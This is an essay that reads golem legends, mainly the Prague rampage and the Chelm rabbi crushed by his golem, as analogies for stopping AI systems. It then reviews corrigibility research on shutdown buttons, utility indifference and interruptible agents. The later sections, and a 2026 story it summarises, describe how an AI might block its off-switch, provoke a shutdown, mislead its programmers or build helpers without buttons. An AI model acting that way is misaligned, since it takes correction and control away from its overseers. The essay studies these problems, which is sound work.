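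Frankl returned to the story in a long poem of 1862. In the lines that Sefaria quotes, a kind of madness seizes the golem as the Sabbath begins. Its eyes roll and burn "like flaming wheels", its breath sparkles with colours, and it starts to destroy the house, whereas Kohn's golem had only made a commotion.

### Why a golem has to rest

The Sabbath commandment applies to a whole household. Exodus 20:10 forbids work by the householder, his children, his male and female servants, his animals and the stranger who lives with him. Deuteronomy 5:14 repeats the list and adds the reason that the servants should rest as their master does.

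A clay man does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and the choice matters because the law treats tools differently. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, records a dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai about processes started on Friday that continue unattended, such as soaking ink or dye (Shabbat 1:5). Shammai's school forbade them unless they would finish before the Sabbath, and the Talmud links this view to a duty to let one's tools rest (Shabbat 18a). Hillel's school allowed them, and its view became the law. If a golem were only a tool, Loew could arguably have set it chopping wood on Friday afternoon and let it continue through the Sabbath.

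In the Prague tales, the golem rests on the Sabbath because it is a servant, although it gets nothing out of resting. Weisel remarks that such servants do not eat or drink, need no wages and work tirelessly. Deuteronomy's reason for the rest, that servants need it, hardly applies to one that never tires. Rest for Weisel's golem means death, since he writes that Loew "made him dead" before the day of rest arrived.

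The weekly stop is therefore a religious duty that falls on Loew, and nobody in Weisel's tale treats it as a safety measure. Loew shows no sign of thinking the golem dangerous until the night it runs wild. If he had feared it, stopping it only once a week would have been strange, since he could have taken the shem out whenever he was not using the golem.

The golem's rampage looks more like a consequence of Loew breaking the Sabbath commandment than of wear and tear that the weekly rest had been preventing without anyone knowing it. Kohn's golem erupts when the congregation sings the psalm, and Frankl's when the Sabbath begins. If the golem had simply run for too long, the trouble could have started at any hour. The tellers also never suggest that the golem learns to expect its weekly interruption or tries to avoid it, a possibility that researchers consider for learning systems that people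 interrupt on a schedule.

### Weisel's dilemma

In Weisel's version, remembering is not enough to solve Loew's problem, because by then the law seems to forbid the remedy. His difficulty, and his way out of it, rest on four premises:

1. The golem is raging, and Loew must take out the shem to stop it.
2. Taking out the shem is work, and the Sabbath forbids all work, "whether creating or destroying".
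3. The Sabbath has already begun in the town.
4. The Sabbath has not yet begun in the Old-New Synagogue, and because this is the oldest synagogue in Prague, "everything depends on it".

The first three premises imply that Loew must leave the golem to rage until Saturday night. Under the fourth, he may still work if the Sabbath has not begun in the place that determines when it starts.

The second premise is less secure than Weisel suggests. The Mishnah lists thirty-nine kinds of forbidden work (Shabbat 7:2). Demolishing and erasing are among them, but the rabbis understood these as steps towards making something, and the Mishnah specifies erasing "in order to write". Someone who merely destroys is exempt from punishment (Shabbat 13:3), though he still should not do it. Pulling a slip of parchment from a mouth doesn't erase anything. Weisel could reply that it kills a servant, and slaughtering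 is also on the list, but that depends on whether a golem counts as alive. Loew probably faced some prohibition, though not the gravest kind.

Premises three and four can both be true only for a short time on a Friday. Jewish law lets a congregation begin the Sabbath before sunset, and singing Psalm 92 became one way of doing so, but no one may postpone the Sabbath past nightfall. The rest of the town must therefore have begun early, while it was still light, and the Old-New Synagogue must have been behind. After dark, Loew's argument would have failed whatever the congregation was singing.

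The claim that everything depends on the oldest synagogue is the weakest part. I know of no general rule that gives a town's oldest congregation this authority. The *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code, suggests the opposite, since it requires the minority to follow once most of a community has accepted the Sabbath. Weisel may have been reporting a local belief about the synagogue's standing, or he may have wanted to honour the synagogue.

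### The rule that saving life comes first

Weisel leaves out the rule in Jewish law that any possible danger to life overrides the Sabbath (Mishnah Yoma 8:6). The Talmud collects several arguments for this rule (Yoma 85b). Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya reasons that it is right to profane one Sabbath for a person so that he can keep many more. Samuel, a third-century Babylonian authority, cites Leviticus 18:5, which says that people shall live by the commandments, and concludes that they should not die by them. Rava, who made the silent man, prefers Samuel's argument because it covers cases where death is only possible, while the others justify breaking the Sabbath only when death is otherwise certain.

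A golem that throws rocks and pulls down houses in a crowded quarter is clearly a possible danger to life. In the Mishnah's next case, which resembles Weisel's scene, a building collapses on the Sabbath, and rescuers dig through the rubble even if they do not know whether anyone is under it (Yoma 8:7). By the same reasoning, Loew could have torn out the shem at midnight, well after the Sabbath had begun. The situation in the first premise therefore lifts the prohibition in the second, which makes the fourth premise unnecessary.

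Working out which congregation had reached which prayer might even do harm, since any time Loew spent on it would have put lives at risk over a question that did not matter. The Jerusalem Talmud praises the person who acts quickly in such an emergency and compares the one who stops to ask for a ruling to a shedder of blood (Yoma 8:5).

Weisel has two possible defences, but both have problems. The first is that he mentions no injuries, and the law does not set the Sabbath aside to protect property alone. But people were close enough to see the rampage and run for help, and flying rocks are dangerous even if they hit no one. The second is that rescuers should avoid breaking the Sabbath when this causes no delay, and that Loew was glad to find he could avoid it. This would be good law, but Weisel writes that "the difficulty was great", which suggests a real obstacle rather than a scruple Loew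 could satisfy on the way.

The historical Loew, a leading Talmudist, would have known at once what to do. Gelbin says Weisel was a physician. A Jewish physician had more reason than most people to know when he could work on the Sabbath, so Weisel may have ignored the rule because the story is more exciting without it.

### One act, two kinds of stop

On an ordinary Friday, Loew takes the shem from the golem's mouth, intending to put it back after the Sabbath. This stop is a pause, even though Weisel calls the golem dead. On the last night Loew takes the shem out again, and the golem never works again. Someone who saw only the removal could not have told whether it was a pause or a termination.

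One difference is that the golem's body crumbles on the last night. It evidently stayed whole on earlier Fridays, or Loew would have had to build a new servant every week. Weisel doesn't explain this. A golem that loses its life in the middle of a rampage would fall harder than one standing quietly in the house, and Loew tears the shem out rather than taking it out as he normally would have.

The stop became final because it broke the golem's body and because Loew then decided not to make another, though he still had the shem and the skill to do so. Weisel places this decision after the collapse, when the sight of it has frightened Loew. While running to the golem, Loew wanted it to stop, but nothing in the text shows that he had already decided whether it would ever start again. In Rosenberg's book, by contrast, Loew plans the golem's end in advance.

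Modern retellings often lose this distinction. In the Jewish Museum in Prague's *The Golem of Prague*, the golem turns violent one Sabbath evening and the rabbi erases the first letter of *emet*. This version combines the Prague rampage with the erased letter of the Polish tales and omits the weekly removal of the name. Without a routine pause for the rabbi to forget, the guardian turns violent for no stated reason, and the only stop is the final one. The University of Oregon's summary of Gurley's account keeps the weekly removal, so the rabbi is still partly responsible for the disaster.

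### A stop that someone has to remember

Weisel compares the golem to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797). The apprentice makes a broom carry water, floods the house and cannot remember the word that would stop it. The broom stops when his master comes home and says the word. Gelbin notes that Jewish authors of the 1840s were the first to suggest that Goethe had taken his idea from the golem. Gelbin also notes that later writers used the poem as a model when they embellished the golem tale.

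Unlike the apprentice, who has forgotten how to stop the broom, Loew knows how to stop the golem and has done it every week, but this time he forgets to do it. More knowledge would have saved the apprentice, whereas Loew needed a reminder or a golem that stopped by itself.

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if neglect or breakdown leaves it in a safe state, which for many machines means stopped. On a train with a dead man's handle, for example, the driver has to keep a spring-loaded handle or pedal pressed while the train is moving. If he faints or dies and lets go, the spring pushes it back, which cuts the power and applies the brakes even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. Loew's golem lacks this protection, because it keeps going until he makes an effort to stop it.

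A fail-safe golem would need a name that expired, such as one written in ink that faded by Friday afternoon or on a parchment that worked only while the rabbi held the other end. None of the Prague storytellers imagines anything like this. Kohn comes nearest, because his Loew takes the paper out every night and has to put one back before the golem can work. But Loew must then remember to remove it every night, and if he ever forgets, the golem stays awake.

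Fail-safe devices can also fail, because they have to detect neglect correctly. In January 2003 a passenger train derailed at speed near Waterfall in New South Wales, Australia, killing seven people, including the driver. The official inquiry concluded that he had probably had a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept the dead man's pedal down. The pedal could detect pressure but not whether the driver was conscious. Many trains therefore also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to respond at intervals and brakes if he does not. This makes the train safer, but it can also stop the train when a healthy driver is distracted. Loew would have faced the same trade-off with a name that expired every few hours. He would have had to renew it constantly or risk the golem stopping before it had chopped the wood.

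### A stop with a deadline

From Sunday to Friday afternoon, Loew can take out the shem at any time, and forgetting for an hour does no harm. In Weisel's account of the law, once the Sabbath begins, Loew can still reach the parchment in the golem's mouth but is no longer allowed to remove it. The deadline comes from this rule rather than from the golem's body.

The deadline is especially harsh because the warning comes so late. Loew gets no reminder on Friday afternoon, when he could remove the name easily and lawfully. He first learns that he has forgotten when the rampage begins with the Sabbath, just as permission to stop the golem runs out. He has time left only because one congregation is late with its prayers or, in Kohn's version, because the congregation breaks off the service.

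The real rule about saving life removes this trap by lifting the Sabbath deadline as soon as someone may be in danger. The deadline still applies on ordinary Fridays, so a householder who forgot to disable a quiet golem may have to wait until Saturday night. Loew's deadline can have this exception because other people made it and could decide when it should not apply. A rabbi's ruling cannot remove the deadline in the Polish tales, where the golem grows until its master can no longer reach its forehead.

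## The maker crushed under the golem of Chelm

In the tale of the golem of Chelm, the rabbi stops his golem but dies doing so. The first printed version is in Christoph Arnold's letter of 1674, most of which Culture.pl gives in English. Arnold first describes what he believes is a general custom among Polish Jews. After certain prayers and fasts, they shape a man out of clay and pronounce the name of God over it, and it comes to life. It cannot speak, but it understands orders and does all kinds of housework, and they never let it leave the house. They write *emet* on its forehead. The golem is very small at first, but it grows every day until it is bigger than anyone else in the house. When its strength begins to threaten them, they quickly rub out the aleph, and it collapses into clay.

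Arnold then tells of a Rabbi Elias who waited too long, until his golem had grown so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. He told the golem, as his servant, to pull off his boots for him, expecting it to bend down far enough for him to erase the aleph. It did, and he erased the letter. But he was sitting on a bench in front of the golem, and when it turned back into clay, its whole weight fell on him and crushed him.

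Arnold does not mention Chelm, but historians identify his Elias with Elijah of Chelm, who also had the title Baal Shem, "master of the name". The letter is in Wagenseil's edition of *Sotah*, the part of the Mishnah about the ordeal in which a priest washes off the name of God. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), a blog post that reproduces the passage, places it among notes that Arnold sent to Wagenseil.

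Summaries and translations of the letter differ in small ways. The makers keep feast days in Culture.pl's English version, but fast days in an English version of Grimm's text, which repeats the passage. Fasting fits better with the purification that Eleazar of Worms required. *On the Golem of Chelm* describes the golem as made of lime rather than clay. Gelbin puts the word *emet* on an amulet and leaves out the boots, so in her summary the golem simply falls over when the rabbi tries to lay it to rest.

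Some English versions leave it unclear whether the golem was to take off its own boots or its master's. Pulling off a master's boots was ordinary work for a servant, and it explains why the rabbi was sitting on the bench, in the golem's way. If the golem had been taking off its own boots, the rabbi could have stood to one side.

### The other versions

Jacob Emden's family tradition is much milder. Leiman translates it from an aside in one of Emden's legal opinions and lists three of Emden's other books for comparison. Elijah sees the golem growing and fears that it will destroy the universe. As he pulls God's name out of its forehead, the golem injures him, scarring his face. It then falls apart and returns to dust. Emden doesn't mention boots, any difficulty in reaching the forehead, or anyone being crushed.

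In this version Elijah fears that the golem will destroy the universe, while in Arnold's it threatens only the household. But he also seems to act sooner here, because he can still reach the golem's forehead, which means it cannot be much taller than he is. A golem that size could hardly destroy the universe, so he must be worried about how large it will grow.

Scholars describe the maker's injury differently. In Leiman's translation, the golem hurts him during the removal, before it collapses. In Culture.pl's account, which follows the historian Hillel Kieval, the collapse cuts and bruises him. In Gelbin's, the golem slaps him. If she is right, Emden's is the only early version in which the golem of Chelm strikes its maker, and the blow might be an attempt to stay alive. It could equally have been clumsiness, since Emden gives no motive.

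An anonymous Polish Kabbalist, writing between about 1730 and 1750, gives the shortest account. Several respectable people had told him that Rabbi Elijah made a golem, which had the word *emet* hanging from its neck and did hard work for him for a long time. Elijah eventually removed the word "for a certain reason", and the golem turned to dust. The Kabbalist does not mention the golem growing or injuring anyone. His Elijah removes the whole word, whereas Arnold's Elias erases one letter.

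Jacob Grimm's text of 1808 follows Arnold closely but drops the rabbi's name. *Retrievals of the Lost Past* (Triple Ampersand, 2022), an essay on Jewish mysticism and film, quotes the first half in an English translation, in which the golem gains weight as well as height every day. In the ending, which is in Sefaria's collection, a man lets his golem grow too tall "out of carelessness" and gives the order about the boots because he is afraid. Arnold does not explain why Elias waited. Grimm blames the owner's carelessness, which makes the tale a warning to anyone who owns a golem.

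Rabbi Loew had no warning before his golem ran wild. The owner of a growing golem can see the danger increase every day, but it is never clear that he must act on that particular day, so he can easily put off shutting the golem down.

The Jews of Chelm told a later version in which the golem was a protector. According to the town's memorial book, compiled after the Second World War, the golem stood in the market with an axe and killed any peasant who was about to beat a Jew. On other days it did manual work for the rabbi's household and in the house of study. When the local landowner learned how strong it was, Elijah led it to the synagogue attic, removed God's name from it, which turned it into a heap of clay, and locked the door.

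| Version | Why the maker stops the golem | Where the writing is | How he stops it | What happens to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnold, 1674 | It has outgrown him | Forehead | Erases the aleph as it takes off his boots | The clay crushes him |
| Polish Kabbalist, about 1730–1750 | "A certain reason" | Neck | Takes away the whole word | Nothing |
| Emden, 1748 and later | He fears for the universe | Forehead | Pulls out God's name | Scar on the face |
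| Grimm, 1808 | It has outgrown him through carelessness | Forehead | Erases the aleph as it takes off his boots | The clay crushes him |
| Chelm memorial book, 20th century | The landowner has learned of its strength | Not told | Withdraws God's name in the attic | Nothing |

### Why the rabbi dies only in the Christian versions

The rabbi dies in the versions by Arnold and Grimm, who were Christians, and survives in those by Emden and the Kabbalist, who were Jews. Grimm was republishing Arnold, so the fatal ending comes from a single report.

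Gelbin, who doubts that the golem story grew out of Yiddish popular culture, regards Arnold's letter as the template for today's version. She argues that Jewish writers kept trying to reclaim the story from Christian accounts like his. Several of these accounts were hostile, including that of Samuel Brenz, the convert whom Aufhausen answered in 1615. In 1714 Schudt took the story of Rabbi Elias as evidence of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". Gelbin finds that German Romantic writers borrowed Schudt's negative view and made the golem a sign of a supposed Jewish essence. Achim von Arnim, Grimm's publisher, was the first of them to turn the story into extended fiction. His dining club excluded Jews and even Jewish converts.

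Gelbin calls Emden's milder ending a significant departure from Arnold's version, which implies that Arnold's came first, though she does not claim that Arnold invented the maker's death. Arnold's version was the first in print, but the story Emden heard from his father may be just as old.

Christian writers had a motive to favor the fatal ending, since someone who considered golem-making a sin might like a story in which it kills the sinner. Arnold shows little sign of this motive. He presents the story as one Polish Jews tell, and he attributes the death to the weight of the clay without calling it a punishment. Emden's family had a motive to avoid the fatal ending, since few people would want to remember that their ancestor died under his own servant while it was pulling off his boots. The Kabbalist had no known connection with the family, so his account is a useful check. It is very short,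 but it would have been strange for him to leave out a rabbi's death under his own golem.

The two endings may have circulated side by side. Jewish Renaissance (2021) describes the tale as popular in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Poland, and popular stories usually vary. Too few texts survive to show how popular it was or which ending most people told.

The fatal ending became famous through Grimm. Culture.pl suggests that this ending may have reached Mary Shelley, who recalled reading German ghost stories beside Lake Geneva in 1816, two years before she published *Frankenstein*. Her party read *Fantasmagoriana*, a French translation of German tales, and it contains no golem. She could have heard of Grimm's piece another way, but there is no evidence that she did.

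### How Chelm and Prague became one story

In the early Prague versions the rabbi survives and there is no boots trick, but modern retellings often mix the two traditions. Culture.pl reports that some scholars think the tale reached Prague by the middle of the eighteenth century, probably through Hasidim. Triple Ampersand dates the merging of several legends into one about Rabbi Loew to around the same time. The Hasidic movement only began in the eighteenth century, so Hasidim would have had to carry the tale very quickly. Dekel and Gurley place the emergence of the Prague legend later, in the first half of the nineteenth century.

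Wegener's 1920 film combines the life-giving word from the Polish tale with the removable paper from the Prague one. As Triple Ampersand describes it, Rabbi Loew forces a demon to reveal the word, which is *emet*, spelled "Aemaet". He writes it on paper and fixes the paper to the golem's chest in a star-shaped holder. At the end, the golem picks up a little girl, which brings the star within her reach. She pulls it off out of curiosity, and the golem collapses without anyone having planned to stop it.

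The Chelm tale probably borrowed from Prague too. Its early versions lack the attic and the defence of the Jews, both familiar from the Prague legend. Culture.pl notes that people said the golem's remains lay in the locked attic of Chelm's Old Synagogue, as people said in Prague. The Germans destroyed the synagogue in 1940 and 1941, so this can no longer be checked. Chelm may have had its own attic legend, but the memorial book came after Rosenberg had made the golem famous as a protector, and its golem, which guards the market with an axe, fits that later fashion.

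### What the boots trick got wrong

In Arnold's version, four things together cause the rabbi's death. The letter he must erase to stop the golem is on its body, and the golem has grown so tall that he can't reach it. The golem still obeys him, so he can order it to bring the letter down to him, but the order he chooses also brings the rest of its body down over him.

A fifth condition is that the golem loses its balance when the aleph is erased. A living golem holds itself up, as a person does when bending over to pull off someone's boot, but a golem without its aleph can't. The change must also be immediate. The golem in the Tetragrammaton commentary went on talking after its aleph had gone, and a delay like that would have given Elias time to get off the bench.

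Of these conditions, the order he gave was the easiest for the rabbi to change. If he had stood beside the golem and told it to pick something up from the floor, it would still have lowered its forehead, and it would probably have fallen forwards, past him.

On Arnold's account, the rabbi could probably have given the golem an open order instead of deceiving it. The golem in this version never refuses an order or shows any wish to go on living, and Arnold describes it as understanding what people tell it to do. Arnold calls the rabbi's order a trick, which suggests that the rabbi wanted to hide his purpose. The golem might have guessed it if he had told it to kneel and hold still. But if an open order would have worked, the rabbi died because he feared disobedience from a servant that had always obeyed him.

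An obedient golem could still be dangerous in other ways. Culture.pl recounts a tale from Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, about a golem that Rabbi Dovid Yaffe made around 1800. It lit the stoves on the Sabbath, when Jews may not light fires, following orders he gave it the day before. One order contained a mistake that nobody could correct in time, and by obeying it the golem started a fire that burned down the whole town. Afterwards the rabbi told his children never to become rabbis.

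### Height, reach and weight

None of the early texts gives the golem a height or a weight, so the figures here are only an illustration. A man 1.75 metres tall who weighs 70 kilograms has a volume of about 70 litres. Wet clay is roughly 1.8 times as heavy as water, so a clay man of the same size would weigh about 125 kilograms. If it keeps its proportions as it grows, its weight increases with the cube of its height:

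weight = 125 kg × (height ÷ 1.75 m)³

When the golem grows 10 per cent taller, it becomes about 33 per cent heavier. Its forehead is at about 93 per cent of its height, and the rabbi can reach about 2.1 metres when standing on the floor with his arm raised.

| Height of golem | Height of forehead | Weight | Can the rabbi reach the letter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 m | 0.93 m | about 23 kg | Yes |
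| 1.75 m | 1.63 m | about 125 kg | Yes |
| 2.25 m | 2.1 m | about 270 kg | Only just |
| 3.50 m | 3.26 m | about 1,000 kg | No |

When the golem is about 2.25 metres tall and weighs 270 kilograms, the rabbi can no longer reach its forehead. But even at his own height, it is heavy enough to kill him if it falls on him. Erasing the letter therefore becomes dangerous well before the forehead is out of reach, so an owner who judges the danger by whether he can still touch it will feel safe for too long.

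The rabbi would have had plenty of warning. A golem growing one centimetre a day would take fifty days to go from 1.75 to 2.25 metres. In Arnold's account, the owners also keep the golem indoors, and at 2.25 metres it would have had trouble standing upright in many houses. The rabbi might have noticed it stooping before he noticed that he could not reach its forehead.

### Whether he could have survived

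The simplest remedy is to erase the letter while the golem is still small. At one metre tall it weighs about as much as a large bag of cement, and a man could catch it. But a golem that small cannot do much housework, so its owner would have to give it up just as it was becoming useful and then make another. The owners in Arnold's general account wait until the golem is bigger than they are, so they stand within arm's length of more than 125 kilograms of clay when they stop it. Arnold mentions no accidents among them. Perhaps an upright golem crumples on the spot, whereas a leaning one falls in the direction it leans.

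The Vilna Gaon, the leading rabbi of eighteenth-century Lithuania, told a pupil that he had once begun to make a golem. According to Culture.pl, he saw a figure moving above his head, took it as a sign from heaven and gave up.

The rabbi could reach the letter with a wet sponge on a pole. To be safe, he would have to stand at least the golem's height away, in case it toppled like a tree. If he held the pole at shoulder height, about 1.4 metres, it would need to be about 2.4 metres long for a golem of 2.25 metres, and about 4 metres long for a golem of 3.5 metres. He could do this outdoors but hardly in a kitchen, and the golem would have to keep still. It would not matter much if the sponge also wiped away the other two letters, because in the Kabbalist's version removing the whole word turns the golem to dust.

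Moving the letter lower down gives the rabbi more time, but if he uses all of it, he has to stop a much heavier golem, and he still has to stand next to it. The Kabbalist's golem wears the word on its neck, at perhaps 85 per cent of its height, which the rabbi could reach until the golem was about 2.5 metres tall and weighed about 350 kilograms. With a star on its chest, as in Wegener's film, he could wait until it was about 2.9 metres tall and weighed nearly 600 kilograms. A letter on its heel would stay within reach at any size, but he would have to crouch at the feet of a figure that might fall backwards.

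A removable name would be better because the rabbi could tie a cord to it and pull it out from across the yard. A cord would not work on a letter written in the clay, and a name embedded in the forehead, as in Emden's version, might not come out cleanly.

Another way to keep the golem from crushing its maker is to support it before it falls. Props would have to be in place before anyone touched the letter, and for a golem 3.5 metres tall they would have to bear up to a tonne. It would be far easier to use the floor. If the rabbi told the golem to lie on its back, even a golem that tall would have its forehead well under a metre from the ground, and he could kneel beside its head and rub out the aleph. The clay would then have almost no distance to fall. This works for a golem of any size and takes only one order.

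Elias might not even have needed to go near the golem. In the Tetragrammaton commentary, the golem scraped off its own aleph with a knife. Elias could have told his golem to wash its face, then waited in the next room. Arnold does not say that only the maker can erase the letter.

Like the boots trick, both of these remedies require the golem to obey. If it had stopped obeying, its maker would have had only the pole, and even that would have been hard to use on a moving golem.

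### The tale in 2026

A short story posted in July 2026 on an online forum about AI risk retells the Chelm tale with many additions. Its author, whose grandfather was born in Chelm, calls golems a well-worn comparison for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The story is modern fiction, so it isn't evidence about the old tale, but it changes the conditions under which the maker has to stop his golem.

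Rabbi Eliyahu writes *emet* on the golem's forehead and also puts God's name in its mouth, so he has both the Polish and the Prague ways of stopping it. Unlike the older golem, this one speaks, and it keeps asking what its duty is. At first he takes the name out every Friday, and the golem stands in the attic as lifeless earth until the Sabbath is over. Then, one winter, wolves and bandits come. The rabbi reasons that the town is most exposed on the Sabbath, when Jews may not take up weapons, and that clay is not bound by the commandments. From then on, he leaves the name in on Fridays.

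Unlike Loew, who forgets the weekly stop, the maker in Chelm suspends it for a reason that makes sense at the time, and he never resumes it. He also loses the one day a week when the golem stood still and he could have checked how much it had grown.

Meanwhile the town comes to rely on the golem. It builds houses and a wall. After it kills a band of raiders, the guards stop keeping watch, and the smith stops making tools because nobody uses them. Then one child pushes another beside a well, and the golem, whose duty is to protect the town's children, kills the one who pushed. The rabbi reviews his orders and finds that the golem carried out every one. His problem is similar to Rabbi Yaffe's in Drahichyn, except that this rabbi cannot find the mistake.

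By now the rabbi cannot reach the golem's forehead. He asks it to pick up a book, and it picks it up with its arm stretched out and its head held high, looking him in the eye. He tries the boots trick, and it kneels with its back to him. Finally he tells it that its duty is to receive a blessing, and it kneels facing him. He erases the aleph, and the clay buries him. The town, which had given up its own guards long before, wakes up without its rabbi or its protector.

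In Arnold's letter, stopping the golem kills the rabbi, but the household otherwise loses only a servant. In the 2026 story, the town would have been defenceless even if the rabbi had stepped aside in time, so none of the remedies for reach and weight would have been enough. The story also leaves open why the boots trick fails. The golem obeys both of the rabbi's test orders to the letter but keeps its forehead away from him each time, which could be chance or a way to avoid being stopped without disobeying.

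## What an AI shutdown button has to do

Several writers have compared erasing the aleph to a way of stopping AI. Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, likens golem-making to programming, since both work by entering the right letters. Without its aleph, he writes, the golem is as inert as a bricked phone. It must obey the code on its forehead, whereas telling a human enemy to drop dead achieves nothing. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, finds that the letters in *Sefer Gematriot* nearly anticipate computer code, and he credits the myth with predicting the "control problem" of keeping an AI system from turning against people. Apprich, in the *Introduction* to an academic book, also treats the inscription as code, with one version that starts the golem and a variation that stops it.

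In Rosen's retelling (*Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, 2025), the golem began to defy Rabbi Loew, who "pulled the plug" by erasing the word "truth". Rosen argues from this that developers should build a kill switch into AI systems so that people can do the same.

All four writers rely on a simpler version of the tale than the old texts support. Vudka leaves out the reversed recitation that accompanies the erasure in *Sefer Gematriot*. Dauber says the stories tend to agree on removing the aleph, but the best-known Prague versions use a removable name. The simplification matters most for Rosen's argument, because he recommends a switch based on a story in which the switch simply works.

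The idea of stopping a thinking machine by cutting its power is almost as old as the computer. In a 1951 radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads this as a joke with some common sense in it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes it as a serious warning and asks how hard Turing's remedy would be to carry out. Turing's "even if" fits both readings because it leaves open whether the remedy would work.

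### Why a system might interfere with its button

Unlike the golem in Arnold's letter, which has no reason to keep its aleph, an AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it any desire to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so disabling the switch helps it do its job. Researchers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning that it helps achieve many different final goals.

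Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument proves less than people often think. A system may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want, so staying on could serve one goal and damage another. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so a system whose actions were leading to one might have good reason to stop. Thorstad is right that a reason to stay on need not be decisive, but a designer then has to make sure that other reasons outweigh it, which is harder than it sounds.

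A simple program is easy to stop with a button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that the difficulty arises with systems capable enough to consider other options. Such a system might disable its shutdown code, physically block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build another system without a button.

### Corrigibility and the price of being switched off

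Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. As it changes itself or builds new systems, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

To make this precise, they look at agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. They want a utility function that meets five conditions:

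1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility with a paraphrase of these conditions. They rule out more than resistance to shutdown, since the golem that scrapes off its own aleph would violate the third by shutting itself down.

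The obvious approach is to give the agent one set of payoffs for its normal work and another for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent can then have a reason to block the button if the shutdown payoff is too small, or to provoke the programmers into pressing it if the payoff is too large. Suppose that continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 by blocking the button or raise it to 0.9 by provoking the programmers. Either kind of interference reduces the agent's payoff by 1 if it goes on working.

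| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by blocking the button if the payoff is 2, and by provoking a press if it is 20. It leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interference carried no penalty, this range would shrink to a single value, 10, at which the agent would have no reason to prefer one option to another.

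Setting the payoff for shutdown too high may be the more dangerous mistake. An agent that can't press its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

Soares and colleagues also reject the natural remedy of penalising the agent for tampering. An agent penalised for deception still gains if the programmers believe something false, so it has an incentive to find ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, and would rather build an agent that never has the incentive to mislead.

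### Indifference and its gaps

The table suggests doing this by matching the shutdown payoff to whatever the agent would have gained by carrying on. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a general method of this kind, called utility indifference. The payoff adjusts automatically, so the agent has nothing to gain by making a button press more or less likely.

Whether the method works depends on when the agent calculates the compensation. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a naive version in which the agent receives, for shutting down, what it would expect to gain by carrying on from the moment it reaches the button. By then its prospects may already be poor, for example because people have noticed a fault. If it expects 3 from carrying on, it gets 3 for shutting down. A route that never passes the button might be worth 8, so the agent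 still has an incentive to take it. Carey suggests giving the agent what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

A better calculation does not stop an agent from building helpers that lack a shutdown button. An agent that expects the same payoff whether or not it shuts down has no reason to use resources to keep its button working. If a helper without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find that indifferent agents do not prepare for a possible shutdown instruction and may therefore build helpers that nobody can correct. According to Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Soares and colleagues prove that their own designs fail the fourth condition and conclude that the problem is wide open.

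They also assume that the programmers can already describe a safe shutdown, which they admit is unrealistic. Rabbi Elias's plan had a similar gap, since his golem stopped in a way that killed him.

### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, then at Oxford, asked in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) what such a system learns when people keep stopping it.

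Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a larger reward, say 10 compared with 6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot loses half its trips to these interruptions, going out earns only 5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors. The owner didn't intend this, still wants the boxes fetched, and is happy to carry the robot in when it rains.

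Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to keep interruptions from affecting the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth. While an operator overrides its behaviour, the robot should go on estimating those values as if it were free to choose. Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value by assuming that the system will make the best available choice at the next step, whatever it really does, so the operator's interference does not bias the estimate. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the step the system actually takes, even if an operator forced it, so interruptions distort what the system learns. The remedy is to replace the forced step in the calculation with the one the system would have chosen. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents these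 results as a new approach to corrigibility.

Journalists called the research a "red button" or, as Myers put it in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, a "kill switch". These names are misleading because building the switch is the easy part. The theorems show that some learners will not learn to avoid it. They are much less informative about a system that learns of its button by reading or reasoning, which could have reason to interfere with it before anyone had pressed it.

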